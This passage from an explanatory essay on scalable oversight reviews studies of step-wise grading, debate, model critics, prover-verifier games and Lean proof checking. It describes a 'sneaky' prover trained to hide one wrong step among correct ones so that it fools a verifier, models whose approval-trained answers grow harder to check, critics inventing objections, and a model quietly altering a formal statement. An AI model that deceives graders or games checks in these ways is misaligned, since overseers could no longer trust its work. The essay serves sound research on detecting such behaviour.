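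The claims were not a fair sample of what people might want to check, because the experts who chose them were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment and had been told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. The judges were also not completely isolated. Many judged several steps of the same argument, and the researchers relied on them to report when something they had seen earlier could affect their judgment.

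The errors were also planted, and the experts did not try out different versions to see which ones the judges accepted.

### Later experiments with people

Later research has looked at parts of the problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* that splitting up a model's work can help people a great deal in programming. In their study, 30 programmers spent a total of 177 hours repairing faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for 30 competition problems. Some programmers received the original program, while others received a version that a model had divided into smaller functions, each with a description of its task.

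| Programmers | Programs fully repaired, original version | Programs fully repaired, divided version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts who had the divided programs did slightly better than experts who had the originals. They also took 12 minutes to reach a level of quality that otherwise took 40. The benefit came mostly from the hard problems.

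These programmers had a very different task from the film-review judges. They could see the whole program and test it, and they knew that it needed repair. Since every program was faulty, the experiment couldn't measure false alarms. It also didn't test programs with misleading, subtle errors, which Wen and colleagues name as a limitation.

The way a program was divided also mattered. The model learned how to divide programs from a handful of examples in which one division had helped people more than another. People could not predict which division would help them more. When Wen and colleagues showed them two divisions of the same program, they picked the more helpful one 49.5% of the time. GPT-4, given examples of people's repair experiences, did so 78.1% of the time. People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them, as with the layouts in Lim and colleagues' study.

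In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to the way developers collect feedback for RLHF. They asked 160 people to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Some saw ordinary text, and others saw each reply as a list of short claims, with less relevant claims faded and similar ones linked. The lists improved accuracy by 4.7%, or 6.4% when people were unsure of their choice, and added 18 seconds per comparison.

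But "accuracy" here meant agreement with the preferences recorded in an existing data set, so choosing a persuasive wrong reply would have counted as correct if most people had preferred it. The participants also saw all the claims together and judged the whole reply. Shi and colleagues say their display is unsuitable for judging whether a text is coherent, so it offers little help with an argument whose claims are all true but don't support the conclusion.

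Students could move back and forth between steps in the step-by-step display that Zhou and colleagues tested, so it did not isolate steps as the film-review experiment did.

Even with the full context, people who agree that an argument is wrong may not agree where. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions that recent models had written to very hard physics questions, without planting any errors. In a pilot study, six annotators independently marked 18 of these solutions. This is how often two annotators agreed:

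| Question | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the solution contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step is the first error? | 43.4% |
| Which step is the first error, allowing a difference of one step? | 64.3% |

Some of this disagreement was about definitions. Models sometimes try an approach and abandon it, and the annotators differed most over whether to count such attempts as errors. Yeadon and colleagues decided to accept exploring a bad idea but not making a false statement along the way. Without such a rule, a reward model trained on step labels would learn the annotators' differing habits. The annotators also rated how coherent each solution was, but about 92% of these ratings were the same, so the researchers dropped the question. Simply asking graders about the argument as a whole may therefore reveal very little.

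The main study suggests another problem with judging steps separately. Of its 237 solutions, 24 had a correct final answer but at least one false step. In eight of these, the model made the error in an exploratory passage or repaired it later. In seven, the error concerned a side issue, and in another seven it was a calculation or algebra slip that did not affect the answer. The remaining two lacked a valid argument for their answer. The weakest-link rule would reject all 24 if graders found the errors. To distinguish the two bad arguments from the other 22, a grader has to know what each step contributes to the conclusion, and a step seen alone doesn't show that.

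Yeadon and colleagues also had AI monitors read solutions one step at a time, without seeing the later steps. They reported this test separately from their main comparison, partly because every extra step gives a monitor another chance to raise a false alarm.

No study seems to have trained one model against people who grade whole answers and another against people who grade steps, then compared the two groups of graders. Existing experiments show that splitting up a text can help people find or repair errors. They don't show whether it still helps once a model has learned which steps people accept.

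### The dispute over splitting up hard problems

Some critics doubt that people can divide difficult intellectual work into small pieces, a strategy researchers call problem factorisation, and they think ordinary workplaces have already tested it. A business owner who also knows contract law will usually write a better contract than a business owner and a lawyer working together, because each lacks knowledge that would help them see what the other has missed. Engineers on a design team have to keep explaining their work to each other, since the best solution to a problem with one component may be to change another. Ten people can design something that none of them could design alone, but a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would probably fail, because nobody would understand enough of the whole.

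The organisation behind the film-review study had found something similar in 2018, when it asked people to solve programming problems in relay. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the work to someone new. They solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled that people kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn.

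The critics also worry about persuasion. If a large group divides up a question and each member passes on the answers they find convincing, the answers that reach the top will be the ones that convince people best, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if everyone is honest, and a larger group produces more answers to select from. The effect resembles training a model on approval, even though no model is being trained.

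Defenders reply that the long-term plan is to use copies of an AI system, which would avoid many of the problems of human organisations. Economists trace much of the waste in organisations to conflicting interests, but the copies would share a goal. Developers could also work out an elaborate way for the copies to cooperate, because they would have to teach it to only one model. The relay was a harsher test. One defender had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for the harder problems, because explaining one's work to a stranger takes so long.

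The critics accept the point about elaborate methods of cooperation, but argue that researchers should then test such methods on people now. They find the point about shared goals less convincing, since small companies whose staff all want the same thing still struggle to coordinate.

How well copies of an AI would cooperate matters little for human step graders. A more relevant reply is that grading requires less of people than solving a problem in relay, because someone has already written the argument and divided it into steps, and a grader can usually read the earlier ones. How much this helps depends on the subject, and even a leading critic is more hopeful about mathematics than about questions that involve the real world. In the ball problem, a grader can check the line about five colours using only the problem and the lines before it, but a judge needed the rest of the review to check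 whether the activists were at high school.

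## What helps graders reject a convincing error?

Graders who can't judge a step from the text in front of them need help, such as a clearer solution, a critic, an opponent or a computer that checks proofs. Useful help lowers the false positive rate on convincing errors without making graders reject more sound work. Researchers have rarely tested whether help does this. Wen and colleagues noted that most earlier work on using models to assist graders had never tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. The one exception they name is Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of model-written critiques.

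Methods that help graders catch random mistakes may not help with an error that survived training because people miss it. For example, writing a few more test cases would catch many ordinary bugs, but the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study tended to pass the tests that people write. Changing how the reasoning is presented has also had mixed results. Interactive displays helped students locate planted errors, but rewriting justifications as numbered steps did not reliably help language-model raters.

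### Training a model to be checkable

A model's solutions can become harder to check even when it isn't rewarded for persuading anyone. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-family model on school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose a lot, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and noticeably less accurate than with the model's original solutions. They lost the most accuracy on problems the model often got wrong, where a check is most useful.

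As a remedy, the researchers set up a game between two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. The game runs in rounds:

1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, using an answer key, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
2. They assign the prover one of two roles at random. In the helpful role, it should write right solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it should write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
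3. Reinforcement learning trains the prover in both roles. It is a single model, and the prompt determines the role.
4. The prover's new solutions go into the training data for a fresh verifier, and the next round starts.

The reward depends on how far a solution's score lies above or below the average for its batch. With made-up scores, it works like this:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
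|---|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | +0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right or wrong, unconvincing | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

Ordinary RLHF would give the first two rows the same reward. Here, the helpful prover loses reward for a convincing wrong solution, and the verifier keeps learning from the sneaky prover's best attempts.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of convincingness, but the game worked less well. They suspect the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking any mathematics. A human grader who learns to spot a model's style of bluffing could also start judging by style instead of checking the mathematics.

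Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the sneaky prover's flaws became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then reasonably rounds up to four gallons and charges each flatmate $100, but they need only three gallons and owe $75 each.

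When GPT-4 rated small portions of such solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest stayed very low. The sneaky prover had learned to surround one bad step with good ones. Step grading helps most with solutions like these, because a grader who checks the division finds the error. The researchers had asked for these errors, but training had also favored the ones that got past a grader, so they are closer than most planted errors to those that RLHF might produce.

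In the main human trial, 75 people judged balanced sets of right and wrong solutions, again with 45 seconds for each. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgments. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before training, and more of them were right. The model was still less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and think developers might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to write up the solution.

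With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, accuracy is

1 − (false positive rate + false alarm rate) / 2

A rise in accuracy therefore means that the sum of the two rates fell, but the false positive rate itself may not have fallen. An accuracy of 80% could come from passing 30% of wrong solutions and rejecting 10% of right ones, or from passing 10% of wrong solutions and rejecting 30% of right ones. The trial also left out problems that the model always or never solved, roughly a third of the total in each round.

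Evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker and points the other way. In a pilot with ten people and a one-minute limit, graders caught a fairly high share of the sneaky prover's wrong solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues consider the pilot flawed because the graders saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The same pilot found no significant change in human accuracy when the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, as in RLHF.

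The game seems to make an honest model easier to check, but it hasn't made people better at catching a dishonest one. It also needs an answer key during training, and the researchers tried it only on school mathematics.

### Critics

A critic writes an objection to a solution without changing the solution itself. For the ball problem, it might point out that Bob holds two balls of the colour he has just received. The grader then has one claim to check, which is easier than finding the flaw unaided. OpenAI researchers trained models to write such objections to written answers (Saunders et al., 2022) and to code (McAleese et al., 2024).

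Critics also invent flaws. The illustrative grader accepts 60% of correct ten-step arguments and 19% of ten-step arguments with one flawed step. Suppose a critic exposes half of the flawed arguments this grader would have accepted, but also makes up an objection to 40% of all arguments, and the grader always believes the made-up objections.

| Illustrative grader | Correct arguments accepted | Flawed arguments accepted | Accepted arguments that are right |
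|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 19% | 76% |
| With a critic that invents no flaws | 60% | 9% | 86% |
| With a critic that invents flaws | 36% | 6% | 86% |

The invented objections don't raise the share of accepted arguments that are right, and they lead the grader to reject two-fifths of the correct arguments that would otherwise have passed. If critics were judged by how many errors they help people catch, the third row would look like the best of the three.

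Graders can easily check an objection to a sum and dismiss it if it is wrong, but a made-up objection to a subtle inference may be as hard to see through as the original error. Training a critic on people's approval of its objections would also reward it for making them sound damaging. Developers could avoid this by training critics on solutions with known errors, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to supply these solutions.

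People also have to take the help seriously. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants saw long answers by GPT-4 and could check the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to evaluate them. The paper emphasises how hard it is to give people meaningful help when they have the output of a system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

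### Debate

In a debate, the objections come from an opponent arguing for a different answer. In an early experiment summarised by Kirchner and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not make judges with limited time more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that human judges did better with debate than with "consultancy", in which a judge hears only one adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and for the wrong one otherwise. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models helped non-expert judges, both people and models, even though they had trained the debaters only to be persuasive.

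That last result seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that optimising for approval made people worse judges. The likely explanation is that the debate judges also heard from an opponent. An adviser who quotes selectively from a story can mislead a judge who hears nobody else, but an opposing debater can quote the passage that the adviser left out. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment also had no time limit, which may also have helped.

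Debate between two opposed answers also has advantages as a test. Accepting the wrong answer means rejecting the right one, so judges can't become more accurate just by being stricter or more lenient. One debater argues as well as they can for the wrong answer, so the errors are meant to convince.

But these experiments mostly used QuALITY, as Wen and colleagues did. The debaters had read the story, while the judges in the later experiments had only the arguments and verified quotations. An honest debater could therefore win by supplying a missing fact. Step graders can usually see the whole problem but lack the skill or time to judge it, and a true quotation doesn't help if they can't follow the step it supports.

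*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) comes closer to that situation. It tested debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that take expert knowledge to judge. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after the debate (p = 0.028). Those percentages would fit a rise from 38 to 53 right answers out of 92, so the improvement may be about 15 judgments. Judges who were very confident after the debate were more often right, and those who began with less confidence gained more.

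The researchers also claim that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%. The p-value for that rise is 1.0, the highest possible (perhaps because they adjusted it for multiple comparisons), so the rise does not support the claim. Even on the main topics, people were wrong more than 40% of the time after hearing both sides. As the title indicates, weaker AI judges did not benefit as people did, so tests with language models as judges may be a poor guide to human debate.

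Ordinary debate also needs an opponent who can find the flaw. Prover-estimator debate is meant to work without one, but so far it is a theoretical proposal.

### A checker that cannot be persuaded

Even experts find it hard to check mathematics written by models. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford belongs to First Proof, a project in which mathematicians evaluate AI-written proofs. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, he said that a reader would almost want to object, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Readers normally take fluent use of technical terms as a sign of understanding, but a model can use the terms without understanding them. The Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that an international group of mathematicians published in June 2026, also warns of convincing-looking proofs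 that contain an almost invisible error, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms (the assumptions mathematics starts from) or theorems already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any fails. Confident wording has no effect because the kernel doesn't process wording, and it checks the last step of a long proof as strictly as the first. A model trained on the kernel's verdicts can't learn from them which errors readers tend to overlook. It could only exploit a bug in the software or a mistake in the statement people asked it to prove.

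The second problem is more likely. A faithful formal version of the ball problem would list the 30 equally likely pairs of moves and count those after which the bags match. Lean would reject any proof that the count is five, because it is ten. But the person or model writing the statement might repeat the original mistake and define the favourable outcomes as the five colours. Lean would then accept a proof that 5/30 equals 1/6, which is true but doesn't answer the question about the bags.

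People therefore still have to read the formal statement and its definitions and decide whether they express the intended problem. They also have to check that the proof has no gaps. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, Quartz reported that they contained no "sorry" and took this to mean that every step was verified. The absence of "sorry" rules out that kind of gap, but not an added axiom or a formal statement that doesn't match the intended problem.

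The blogger gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written Lean proof just because it compiles, and suggests keeping the theorem statements in a separate folder and using other programs to check that the proof establishes exactly those statements. A person can then focus on the statements, which are usually much shorter than the proofs, and a model can't make its task easier by changing one unnoticed.

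### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain problems.

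The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone who graded only the two dependent manuscripts and accepted the earlier result could have passed every step. A complete Lean proof would have had to include the earlier result, and the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements, or clarify assumptions.

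Checking the rest will take a lot of expert time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Seven struck him as notable, and only one had been checked in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. If he is right, a grader who accepted only the formalised results would avoid nearly all the invalid proofs (a very low false positive rate) but would reject a great many correct ones (a very high false alarm rate).

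A Lean proof also doesn't certify the prose that accompanies it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a 166-page manuscript and a Lean proof. Mathematicians believed the proof was correct but told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that they could learn little from reading it. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the manuscript's argument, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

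If so, the theorem can be true while the written argument contains a mistake that no computer has checked for. A person who grades the manuscript step by step can't use the Lean proof as an answer key for those steps. The proof does show that the conclusion is right, as the final answers did for the people who labelled PRM800K. A grader who knows that may be less inclined to question the manuscript's argument for it.

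Few arguments outside mathematics and computing can be checked this way, because someone first has to turn ordinary language into exact statements. Chen and colleagues' tool, ReasonDiag, tries to do this automatically, but most of the steps it flagged were sound. For the argument about the man cutting a lock off a bicycle, a person would have to decide which unstated premises to write down, and a checker would accept either "he doesn't own the bicycle" or its opposite.
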